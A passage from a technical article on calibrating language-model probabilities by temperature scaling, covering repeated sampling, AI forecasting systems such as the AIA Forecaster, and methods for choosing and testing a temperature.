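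Meyer and colleagues also had to correct errors in the answer key, which raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Such errors distort the fitted temperature. A model that states 91% and is right 91% of the time needs no tempering, but if errors in the key lower its measured accuracy to 86%, the fitted temperature is 1.27.

### Combining the two

*A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that combine repeated answers with a model's assessment of its own answer. Xiong and colleagues tested a simple one that weights each repeated answer by its stated confidence. If three attempts give A with 90%, 90% and 80% confidence, and two give B with 60% each, A gets a probability of 260/380, or 68%, instead of the 60% from counting answers alone.

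For GPT-4 on six datasets, with five attempts per question, this weighting gave an average ECE of 14.8%, worse than the 12.0% from agreement alone. Another method fitted a distribution to the order of several ranked guesses from each attempt, ignoring the stated probabilities, and lowered ECE to 6.9%. The order of a model's guesses may therefore be more reliable than the probabilities it attaches to them, although Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether the advantage remains after tempering.

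Meyer and colleagues averaged stated probability and agreement with equal weights, which changed the Brier score from 0.042 to 0.040 for DeepSeek and from 0.049 to 0.069 for Sonnet. Neither change was statistically reliable. Equal weights make little sense when one signal is much better than the other, and which one is better depends on the questions. Mbacke and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one for the largest GPT-4.1 model. On multiple-choice science questions, stated confidence did so 90% of the time, against 65% for the best measure based on 20 repeated answers. On SimpleQA, repeated answers did better, at 77% against 63% for stated confidence. A forecaster who uses both signals therefore needs questions with known answers to set the signals' weights as well as the temperature.

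## Results from AI forecasting systems

An AI forecasting system answers questions about the future, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. It searches the news, reasons about what it finds and states a probability of "yes", which the test's organisers score once the outcome is known. Most systems forecast each question several times and average the results, so they combine stated probabilities with repeated sampling. ForecastBench, a common test, takes yes-or-no questions from public datasets, such as economic statistics, and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

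In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus's tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that this gap was well within chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench.

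### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Ten copies of the model research a question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found. A supervisor, also a language model, then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the revision. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds by √3, which is tempering at T ≈ 0.58. Neyman and Roughgarden derived this factor for averages of many experts' forecasts.

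Alur and colleagues added the last step because they found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, although in the experiments on quiz questions such training usually made models overconfident.

One example of underconfidence is convincing. Asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record in a month, o3 estimated that the record had about a 0.13% chance of falling in any week, which implies a 99.4% chance of surviving the month. But it answered 97%, and described the final cut from 98% as a hedge. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises 97% to 99.8%. The other example is weak. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, and the index had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but that doesn't show that 60% was too low.

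The main evidence comes from 498 ForecastBench questions, with these single-event Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average probability, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Coefficient fitted on the other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Coefficient fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

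Alur and colleagues lowered the Brier score by 0.0064 by sharpening forecasts with a coefficient of √3, while averaging ten runs lowered it by 0.0042. A coefficient fitted on different data achieved a little over half of the improvement from √3. The best coefficient in hindsight was 2.27 (T = 0.44), but they kept √3 to avoid fitting their correction to the test data.

It isn't entirely clear which forecasts the score of 0.1076 belongs to. Alur and colleagues say they applied √3 to the plain average of the runs, but they give the same score for the full system, which includes the supervisor. The supervisor alone lowered the score to 0.1125. If the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's effect, sharpening lowered the score by 0.0049 instead of 0.0064.

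### Which forecasts supplied the gain

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The arithmetic of the Brier score explains why:

| Stated probability | After multiplying the log-odds by √3 | Sharpening helps if events happen more often than | Gain if the new probability is right, or loss if the old one was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 0.005 |
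| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 0.013 |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 0.014 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 0.006 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 0.002 |

Tempering changes the Brier score most for probabilities around 80% and 20%. Sharpening them can improve the score noticeably, but it does equal harm if the original probabilities were right. For the average score to improve as much as it did, events that the system rated at 70% or 80% must have happened considerably more often than that.

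This shows that the averaged forecasts were underconfident, but hedging may not be the only reason. As with human forecasters, averaging alone can produce underconfidence when the forecasts rest on different information, and each of the ten runs did its own searches. Alur and colleagues also sharpened the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, using the median of about eight people per question. The best coefficient was 1.72, almost exactly √3, so the human medians needed sharpening too, though it helped them less. Sharpening can have improved their score of 0.1110 by at most about 0.003, since the sharpened medians still scored worse than the system's 0.1076.

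Testing √3 on single runs would help separate hedging from the effect of averaging. Alur and colleagues don't report such a test for o3, but a later paper reports one for another model.

### The same correction on GPT-5.1

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. Rohan Alur is an author of both papers. The test used 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 dataset questions released between May and July 2026, and each group counted for half the score.

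| Forecast | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1517 | |
| One run, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| One run, moved towards the average of related questions | 0.1503 | −0.9% |
| The same, moving less reliable forecasts further | 0.1492 | −1.6% |
| The same as the first version, but in log-odds | 0.1552 | +2.3% |
| One run, moved towards zero | 0.1498 | −1.2% |

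Sharpening with √3 made the forecasts worse here. Yuan and colleagues applied it to single runs and give no result for sharpening the ten-run average. They call the forecasts an "ensemble mean" in one sentence of their appendix, but they define them elsewhere as single runs, and the starting score of 0.1517 is the single-run score.

The single runs could still need mild sharpening, with an exponent between 1 and √3, so the result doesn't show that they were overconfident. If the Brier score rises about equally fast on either side of the best exponent, that exponent must be below about 1.37, halfway between 1 and √3. That range includes both sharpening exponents, such as 1.2, and flattening ones, such as 0.8.

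The four forms of shrinkage also don't show whether flattening or sharpening helps, because none of them uses 50% as its target. Three of them move each forecast towards the average for a group of about seven related questions, such as the opposite of the event, its alternatives, and stricter or looser versions of it. That average can be well away from 50%. The fourth lowers every probability, so it flattens an 80% forecast but sharpens a 20% one. Its small gain suggests that GPT-5.1's probabilities of "yes" were slightly too high, an error that tempering can't correct.

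Yuan and colleagues mainly wanted to make forecasts consistent. When they asked GPT-5.1 separately about an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities was typically off from 100% by about 22 percentage points. Sharpening increased this typical error to 27 points, while averaging ten runs reduced it to 11. Forecasts were also less accurate when the question asked about the opposite event, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 for the original questions.

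They then trained a small language model to revise the forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 2.7% when given only the related questions and their probabilities, and by 9.3% when also given GPT-5.1's reasoning. This suggests that correcting the probabilities alone has limited value for these forecasts, though the training penalised large changes, and a correction without that penalty might have gained more. The 9.3% reduction was not reliably better than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs (p = 0.21).

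### Averaging can change the best temperature

The clearest difference between the two tests is the number of runs behind each forecast. Random error makes forecasts from a single run too extreme, as it does for human judges, and this can offset a tendency to hedge. Averaging several runs removes most of the random error but not the hedging.

The published scores show how large the random error was. If s² is the average variance between runs on the same question, averaging n runs lowers the expected Brier score by

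s² × (1 − 1/n)

For GPT-5.1, the improvement of 0.0100 from ten runs gives s² ≈ 0.011, or a typical deviation of about 11 percentage points. For o3, the improvement of 0.0042 gives about 7 points. Ten runs remove 90% of the loss from this error, so unlimited runs would lower GPT-5.1's score by only another 0.001.

Multiplying the log-odds by √3 makes small differences between runs 1.73 times as large for forecasts near 50%, which triples the amount they add to the Brier score. That amount grows by about 60% for forecasts near 70% and shrinks for those above about 75%. Before sharpening, these differences add 0.011 to the Brier score of a single GPT-5.1 run but only 0.0011 to that of an average of ten runs, so sharpening single runs is much riskier than sharpening the average.

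Suppose that a model hedges by dividing the well-founded log-odds by √3, and that each run adds random error with a tenth of the variance of the well-founded log-odds. If both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the best exponent for the average log-odds of n runs is

β = h / (h² + r/n)

where h = 1/√3 is the hedging factor and r = 0.1 is the ratio of the variances.

| Runs averaged | Best exponent | Temperature |
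|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 1.73 | 0.58 |

In this example, a factor of √3 is nearly ideal for an average of ten runs. For a single run, the best factor lies between 1 (no adjustment) and √3, slightly closer to 1, so using √3 brings little or no benefit. The same amount of hedging could therefore produce a clear gain in one test and none in the other. Whether it could produce a loss depends on how much the well-founded log-odds vary, which neither paper reports.

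Averaging a model's forecasts across runs lowers the expected Brier score compared with a randomly chosen run, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it doesn't require questions with known answers. Unlike tempering, it can move a forecast across 50%.

### Other possible reasons for the reversal

GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. Its instructions are unlikely to explain the difference, because they included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have pushed its forecasts towards 50% and made sharpening more useful.

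The mix of questions also changed, with market questions making up only 76 of the 498 in the o3 test but half the score in the GPT-5.1 test. Alur and colleagues also gave o3 the current market price for these questions, which improved the system's Brier score on them from 0.085 to 0.075. Yuan and colleagues instead blocked prediction-market websites. A forecaster with better information can justifiably be more confident, so the same model might need different temperatures with and without the price.

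The questions also come from different periods, 2024 and 2026, and the share of surprising outcomes varies between periods. Neither paper tests whether the change produced by √3 could be due to chance. Many of the dataset questions in the GPT-5.1 sample ask about the same quantity on different dates, so the sample has fewer independent questions than its total suggests.

Neither study therefore isolates the effect of the model, the questions, the market price or the number of runs. A direct test would apply several exponents to single runs and ten-run averages from both models on the same questions, with separate results for market and dataset questions. Yuan and colleagues already have ten GPT-5.1 runs for every question, so they could do the GPT-5.1 half of this test without new forecasts.

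### Live markets and leaked answers

A forecasting system can also be badly overconfident. Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on prediction markets that were still open in August 2025, without showing it the prices, and scored the 64 that closed by 26 August. With search, its Brier score was 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market price. Without search, it was 0.361, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The version without search was confident and often wrong, so strong flattening would have improved its score. If the system still applied its usual sharpening factor of √3, that made the score worse. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that language models hedge regardless of how much information they have.

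Tests on past events can make a system look underconfident if its search results reveal the outcome. The system is supposed to use only information available on the forecast date, but some web pages are updated later. A search for news about a share price in July 2024, for example, can return a page that shows the price a year later. If a system retrieves answers this way but assigns them a probability of only 80%, they will be correct more than 80% of the time, and sharpening will appear to help.

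Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked such information. Removing every response that an automated check had flagged raised the uncorrected Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised the score to 0.1166. Leaks therefore probably don't explain the 0.0064 gain from sharpening, though Alur and colleagues don't report the best coefficient without the flagged responses. Leaks can matter much more with another model. When they tried an open OpenAI model on a different set of questions, 17% of its searches leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

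Access to market prices also makes these results harder to interpret. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices and argues that nobody has shown whether the leading systems forecast independently. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. But if a system does mostly copy the market, a temperature fitted to its forecasts reflects the market's calibration and may not suit questions that have no market.

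### What tournament entrants do

Makers of forecasting bots haven't settled on whether to sharpen or flatten their forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning entrants average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and limit how close a forecast can come to 0% or 100%. The limits guard against overconfidence at the extremes, which sharpening by √3 would increase. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses a survey of entrants for the spring 2026 round. Entrants commonly advised avoiding overconfidence, and they disagreed about whether sharpening helps.

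The tournament's scoring partly explains the caution. On yes-or-no questions, the tournament compares bots with professionals by taking 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the true outcome. Sharpening a 97% forecast by √3 raises it to 99.8%, which adds 2.8 points to the score if the event happens and subtracts about 252 if it doesn't. Sharpening therefore lowers the expected score if more than about 1.1% of the bot's 97% forecasts are wrong. Under the Brier score, the threshold is about 1.6%. One such miss in a hundred questions would lower the average score by 2.5 points, almost ten times the summer gap between the bots and the professionals.

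The tournament also shows a limit to averaging. In the summer round, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging repeated runs of one system mostly cancels random error, but adding weaker systems also brings in poorer judgment. The median of hundreds of bots might also be too cautious, in which case sharpening it could recover part of the loss.

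## Comparing ways to choose the temperature

How to choose T depends mainly on how many questions with known answers are available. A few hundred are enough to fit T directly. With a few dozen, the fit needs a safeguard against sampling noise. With none, T has to come from an accuracy figure, other tasks or other models.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It gives its preferred answer 60% on 30 questions and gets 18 right, 80% on 40 questions and gets 26 right, and 95% on 30 questions and gets 24 right. Its average confidence is 78.5%, but it is right only 68% of the time. Tempering has these effects, with Brier scores in the single-event form:

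| T | 60%, 80% and 95% become | Log score | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 80%, 95% | 0.677 | 0.227 | 0.105 |
| 1.5 | 57%, 72%, 88% | 0.623 | 0.215 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 55%, 67%, 81% | 0.613 | 0.212 | 0.026 |
| 2.1 | 55%, 66%, 80% | 0.613 | 0.212 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 53%, 61%, 73% | 0.619 | 0.214 | 0.056 |
| 4.5 | 52%, 58%, 66% | 0.634 | 0.221 | 0.095 |

All three measures are best at about T = 2.1, so here the choice between them makes no difference.

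### Fitting by the log score

The log score is the usual criterion because its minimum is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro show that its second derivative with respect to β is the average variance of the model's logits under the tempered distribution. A variance can't be negative, so the curve never bends downwards and any local minimum is also the global minimum. The best β is unique as long as the model got at least one question wrong. If the model's confident answers are wrong about as often as they are right, that β can be zero or negative, and the fitted T then grows without limit.

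A very large T suggests a problem with the forecasts themselves. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), the stated confidence of a Llama model needed T = 17.6, which moved every forecast to between 44% and 56%. Those forecasts carry almost no information, and using the model's overall accuracy for every answer would work just as well. A Phi model in the same study needed T = 3.4 and ended with an ECE of 0.047.

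The second derivative also shows how precisely the data determine T. With two answers, each question contributes q(1 − q)ℓ², where q is the tempered probability and ℓ the original log-odds. Over the 100 questions these add up to about 60, so the standard error of β is about 1/√60, or 0.13. The best β is 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.73, which corresponds to temperatures from about 1.4 to 4.5.

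The interval narrows slowly as questions are added. With the same proportions of right answers, 400 questions would give an interval from 1.7 to 2.9, and 1,000 questions would give one from 1.8 to 2.5. With 25 questions, the interval would start at 1.02 and have no upper limit.

This imprecision does limited harm. On these 100 questions, the Brier score is 0.216 at T = 1.4 and 0.221 at T = 4.5, both better than the original 0.227. The model's probabilities clearly need flattening, and the data determine the right amount only roughly, but a rough correction brings most of the gain.

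### Fitting by the Brier score or ECE

Someone who wants a low Brier score can minimise it directly. The score may have more than one local minimum as the temperature varies, so trying a grid of temperatures, for example from 0.2 to 20, is safer than searching from a single starting point. In the example, minimising the Brier score directly loses almost no precision, and the 95% interval for the temperature is 1.35 to 4.65.

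The two criteria can disagree when different forecasts need different corrections, because the log score gives more weight to confident mistakes. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) found such a disagreement when they tested Laya, a small open model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Another language model had written and labelled the 1,065 test questions. The temperature with the best log score was 2.43. It improved the log score for whether the top answer was right from 0.694 to 0.660, but worsened the Brier score for the same event from 0.184 to 0.219 and ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

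The cause was a mixture of two kinds of question. Questions with 12 options needed T = 4.20 and those with three to five options needed T = 0.75, so the single temperature flattened forecasts for the second kind when they needed sharpening. Using a separate temperature for each kind lowered the Brier score to 0.169. Anyone who fits by the log score should therefore check whether the Brier score is worse than at T = 1 and, if it is, split the questions by type.

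ECE is a poor criterion for choosing T because it is noisy and depends on how the researcher groups the forecasts. In Khan and Misri's data, the average ECE across question types before correction ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five grouping rules. A perfectly calibrated model that made the same forecasts on 100 questions would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so the difference between 0.026 at T = 2 and 0.020 at T = 2.1 is too small to favor either temperature.

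If the labels measure the wrong thing, no criterion for choosing the temperature can make up for it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compares temperatures fitted to a single label per question with temperatures that suit the full spread of annotators' answers. The temperatures that suit the full spread were about 1.3 times as high for photographs, where annotators mostly agreed, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The labels were the problem, since a more flexible correction fitted to the single labels left slightly larger gaps.

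### Calibration sets without errors

If the model gets every calibration question right, both the log score and the Brier score keep improving as T falls, so fitting with either one drives T to zero. Mattei and Loureiro point out that a temperature of zero would be correct for a model that is always right, but the more realistic explanation is that the calibration set is too small. A calibrated model that gives 80% to its answer on each of five questions will get all five right about a third of the time, and the fitted temperature would then turn all its future forecasts into certainties.

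There are three common safeguards. The first forbids temperatures below 1. The second, which Berta and colleagues use, mixes a uniform distribution into the tempered probabilities with weight 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration questions. The third pulls β towards 1 by adding a penalty to the total log score. For example, a penalty of 2(β − 1)² suits someone who, before seeing any data, expects β to be within about 0.5 of 1.

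| Safeguard | What 80% becomes after five right answers out of five | T in the 100-question example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.1 |
| No temperature below 1 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Even split mixed in | 91.7% | 2.1, with about 1% of an even split |
| β pulled towards 1 | 85% | 2.0 |

Forbidding sharpening is the simplest rule, but it makes underconfidence, such as that in the detective cases, impossible to correct.

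Mixing in an even split prevents infinite log scores, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen temperature. With T near zero, a 60% forecast and a 95% forecast both end up at 91.7%, so the forecasts no longer show which answer is safer. The mixing also caps every later forecast, at 99.5% with 100 calibration questions and two possible answers.

The penalty limits both flattening and sharpening, and its effect shrinks as evidence accumulates, which makes it the best default of the three. However, it also delays corrections that the model needs. With ten questions in the same proportions as the example, the penalised fit gives T = 1.4 instead of 2.1, while with 1,000 it gives 2.09. The strength of the penalty is a matter of judgment. If similar models have needed T = 4 or 6, it is better to use a weaker penalty or pull β towards a different value.

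### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Sometimes only the model's overall accuracy is known, not which answers were right. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. As T rises, the average probability of the top answer falls steadily from 100% towards 1/K, so exactly one temperature fits any accuracy between those limits. It can be found by repeatedly halving the search range.

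In the 100-question example, average confidence has to fall from 78.5% to 68%. At T = 1.95 the three forecasts become 55%, 67% and 82%, which average 68%. The Brier score is then 0.212, the same to three decimal places as at the best temperature.

Clarté and colleagues compared this method with the log-score fit on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. The two methods gave similar temperatures, for example 1.59 and 1.55 for one network and 2.14 and 2.28 for another. ECE was equal or slightly lower with their method in all eight cases, and the many-answer Brier scores differed by at most 0.003. They also constructed an artificial problem in which their method clearly does better.

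The method requires the model's probabilities on the same questions that the accuracy figure describes. A published benchmark score will do if someone can put the same questions to the model in the same way. The accuracy figure also has to be precise. If a model scores 68% on 100 questions, its true accuracy could easily be 59% or 77%, which correspond to temperatures of about 4.2 and 1.1.

Matching average confidence to accuracy can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model assigns 95% to its answers on half the questions and is right on 80% of them, and assigns 60% on the other half and is right on 75%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 77.5%, so this method leaves the forecasts unchanged. But a temperature of about 1.7 would lower the Brier score by 0.003, because flattening the 95% forecasts reduces the score more than flattening the 60% forecasts increases it.

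### Borrowing a temperature from other tasks

With no known answers for a task, the obvious move is to use a temperature that worked elsewhere. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, show how unreliable that can be. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions, once with a temperature from a set of general instructions and once with a temperature fitted to the same kind of question:

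| Model | ECE without tempering | With a temperature from other data | With a temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The borrowed temperature made two of the four models worse. General instructions are very different from exam questions, though, and borrowing works better between tasks of the same kind.

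Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Thermometer* and tried to improve on it. Thermometer is a small neural network that predicts a temperature from a language model's internal representation of a question. They train it on many tasks with known answers. For a new task, they run it on the questions alone and average the predictions to get one temperature for the whole task.

They tested it on Llama 2 Chat 7B with 57 exam subjects, training on 56 subjects and predicting the temperature for the remaining one. The published Brier scores average the squared errors over the four options, so the table multiplies them by four to give the many-answer form:

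| Source of the temperature | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No tempering | 0.260 | 0.76 |
| One temperature fitted to the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 0.66 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.65 |
| The subject's own answers | 0.062 | 0.64 |

Thermometer did almost as well as fitting the temperature using the correct answers. But the single borrowed temperature achieved about five-sixths of the possible improvement in the Brier score, so most of the gain came from knowing that this model is heavily overconfident on exam questions. On a more varied collection of 23 tasks, the two methods did about equally well with this model.

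Thermometer did better than fitting T to a subject's own questions when the subject had fewer than about 30. It improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A version trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models in the same family. Soumya Ghosh, one of the researchers, told MIT EECS that the method can't yet handle every kind of task, although the team hopes it eventually will (*Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers*).

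Thermometer needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most closed models. A temperature borrowed from another model doesn't require that access, but similar models can need very different temperatures, as the open models that needed 6 and 1.4 showed. Using less than the full borrowed correction is therefore wiser, because a correction that is too small still helps but one that is much too large can do harm. Taking the square root of a borrowed temperature, so that 4 becomes 2, loses some of the gain but makes overshooting much less likely.

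### Using a base model as the reference

Base models are often well calibrated, so their probabilities can replace known answers when choosing T. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, gave a base model and an instruction-trained model the same multiple-choice questions. They then chose the T that brought the instruction-trained model's distributions closest to the base model's in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

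Using all the questions makes T too high. Suppose the instruction-trained model gives A 95% and the base model gives A only 30%. Tempering can't move A below 50%, so the closest match is an even split, and this question favours an infinite T. But the base model's low probability for A may only mean that it is wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions on which both models choose the same answer.

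For the instruction-trained Gemma 3 12B on the 57 exam subjects, this method lowered ECE from 23.7% to 8.6% and the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.154. Temperatures fitted to each subject's small set of known answers gave an ECE of 9.7% and a Brier score of 0.159. The method also worked on GPT-4o, whose base version nobody outside OpenAI can use. With three small open base models as references, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, and its Brier score fell from 0.216 to about 0.15.

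Using only the answers the two models share introduces its own error, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a base model is right on 60% of two-answer questions and gives its answers 60% probability, and a stronger model is right on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 56% of the questions, and the shared answer is right 86% of the time. Matching the base model's 60% on those questions would flatten the stronger model's probabilities far too much. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the problem, but the problem is likely to grow as the gap in ability widens.

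The experiments took GPT-4o's answer distribution directly from its token probabilities. Where these aren't available, smoothed frequencies from repeated answers could in principle replace them, but this would add sampling error.

For open questions, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's confidence instead of tempering it. It gives the instruction-trained model's answer to its base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this lowered the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.172, almost as good as the 0.170 from a temperature fitted to known answers. On Natural Questions it lowered the score from 0.388 to 0.235, while the fitted temperature reached 0.174. The ECE there was still 0.246, so the base model was a poor guide to accuracy on those questions. The method also needs the weights of the matching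 base model, which developers of closed models don't release.

### Corrections with more adjustable numbers

A more flexible correction can fix errors that a single temperature can't, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same data. In the 100-question example, the most flexible correction replaces probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95% with the observed frequencies of 60%, 65% and 80%. That lowers the Brier score to 0.2110, only 0.0008 below the 0.2118 from tempering.

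On new questions the order reverses. If the observed frequencies are the true ones, estimating three frequencies from 100 questions adds about 0.0063 to the expected Brier score, while estimating one temperature adds about 0.0018. The flexible correction would need more than about 530 calibration questions to do better.

Khan and Misri measured the same trade-off on Laya by limiting the number of labelled questions of each type. Without correction, the average ECE was 0.143. A temperature per type lowered it to 0.089 with ten questions and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the top answer and adds a constant, needed about 20 questions to reach a similarly low error. Replacing confidence with the accuracy of its group needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling began to outperform the temperature at 40 questions and reached 0.046 with 320. The questions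 were synthetic, and their errors were large enough to correct with little data, so these question counts are closer to a minimum than a recommendation.

*CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of correction methods, found that smooth corrections beat those that sort forecasts into groups. Grouping methods ranked well on ECE but did badly on the Brier score, which is another reason not to choose a method by ECE. Among flexible methods, fitting a spline (a smooth curve) did much better than isotonic regression.

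Shen and colleagues found that using the temperature Thermometer predicts for each question worked slightly less well than using the average of its predictions over the task. A prediction for one question is noisy, and averaging reduces the noise.

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) adjust the confidence for each question based on how the model reacts to distraction. They repeat the question with a distraction added, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. They then record how often the model changes its answer, weighted by its confidence in the new one (μ), and how far its average confidence moves (δ). The ratio (1 − μ)/δ measures how steady the model is. A curve with two fitted parameters converts this ratio into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence.

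This method lowered ECE from 23% to 7% on average across seven tasks and six models. It works on closed models and needs only a small calibration set, but each question takes at least one extra query for every option the model didn't choose. The factor is always below 1, so the method can't correct underconfidence.

The classifier that Mbacke and colleagues built for closed models uses the most data. It predicts whether an answer is right from the stated confidence, the variation among repeated answers, and the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a reference set. They compared it with a single temperature on stated confidence for three GPT-4.1 models and four datasets. The classifier had the lower ECE in six of the 12 comparisons, the temperature had the lower ECE in five, and one was a tie. The temperature's advantage was never more than 0.013. The classifier's largest advantage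 was on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.040 and the temperature's was 0.183.

The classifier lowers calibration loss, and it also lowers refinement loss, which no temperature can do. For the largest model on SimpleQA, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 63% for stated confidence. But the datasets had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions. The classifier also gives only the probability that the chosen answer is right, so anyone who needs a whole distribution still has to divide the remaining probability among the other answers.

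| Correction | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One temperature | From 10 labelled questions if the error is large; several hundred for a precise T |
| Platt scaling | From 20 to 40 labelled questions of each type |
| Isotonic regression | From 80 labelled questions of each type |
| CaliDist | A small labelled set and several extra queries per question |
| Classifier | Thousands of labelled questions |
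| Thermometer | No labels for the task, but ten or more other labelled tasks and the model's internals |

### A procedure for a hidden distribution

1. Estimate the distribution. Settle the list of answers and the prompt, then put each question to the model about ten times with the options in varying order, or ask it to state a probability for every answer. Use the same method and the same number of answers for calibration questions and real ones, because a temperature for an average of ten forecasts may not suit a single forecast.

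2. Smooth the result before choosing T, and don't change the smoothing afterwards. Laya's probabilities came rounded to four decimal places, with many zeros. When Khan and Misri replaced the zeros with one billionth, the 12-option questions needed T = 4.20. With 0.00005 instead, they needed 2.25. Calibration after tempering was almost the same either way, but using one setting's temperature with the other setting's smoothing would have been a serious error.

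3. Choose T by the best method the data allow. With 100 or more known answers, fit it by the log score and check the Brier score. With fewer, add the penalty that pulls β towards 1. With only an accuracy figure, match average confidence to it. With no answers at all, use a reduced version of a temperature from the same model on similar questions, and keep T = 1 if there is no evidence about the direction. A default such as the √3 of the AIA Forecaster belongs only where forecasts come from a similar system and a similar average.

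4. Test T on questions that played no part in choosing it. When known answers are scarce, split them into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and rotate. In the 100-question example, tempering lowers the Brier score by 0.015, and it would take about 190 test questions for a gain of that size to stand out clearly from chance. It is also worth holding out a whole topic or source. A temperature per question type lowered average ECE for 31 of the 33 versions of Laya that Khan and Misri tested when they split the questions at random, but for only 21 when they held out a whole set.

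5. Recheck T whenever the model, the prompt, the search tools or the kind of question changes. Training alone took one Gemma model's temperature from about 6 to 1.5. Providers may also apply a temperature of their own, and a fitted T multiplies it. Laya's files specified T = 0.1006 for questions with 11 or more options, which its software raised to 0.5, so the extra 4.20 brought the total to 2.1. If the provider later corrected its own setting, keeping the 4.20 would flatten those forecasts far too much. Saving the untempered probabilities makes it possible to fit a new temperature as soon as enough new questions have known answers.
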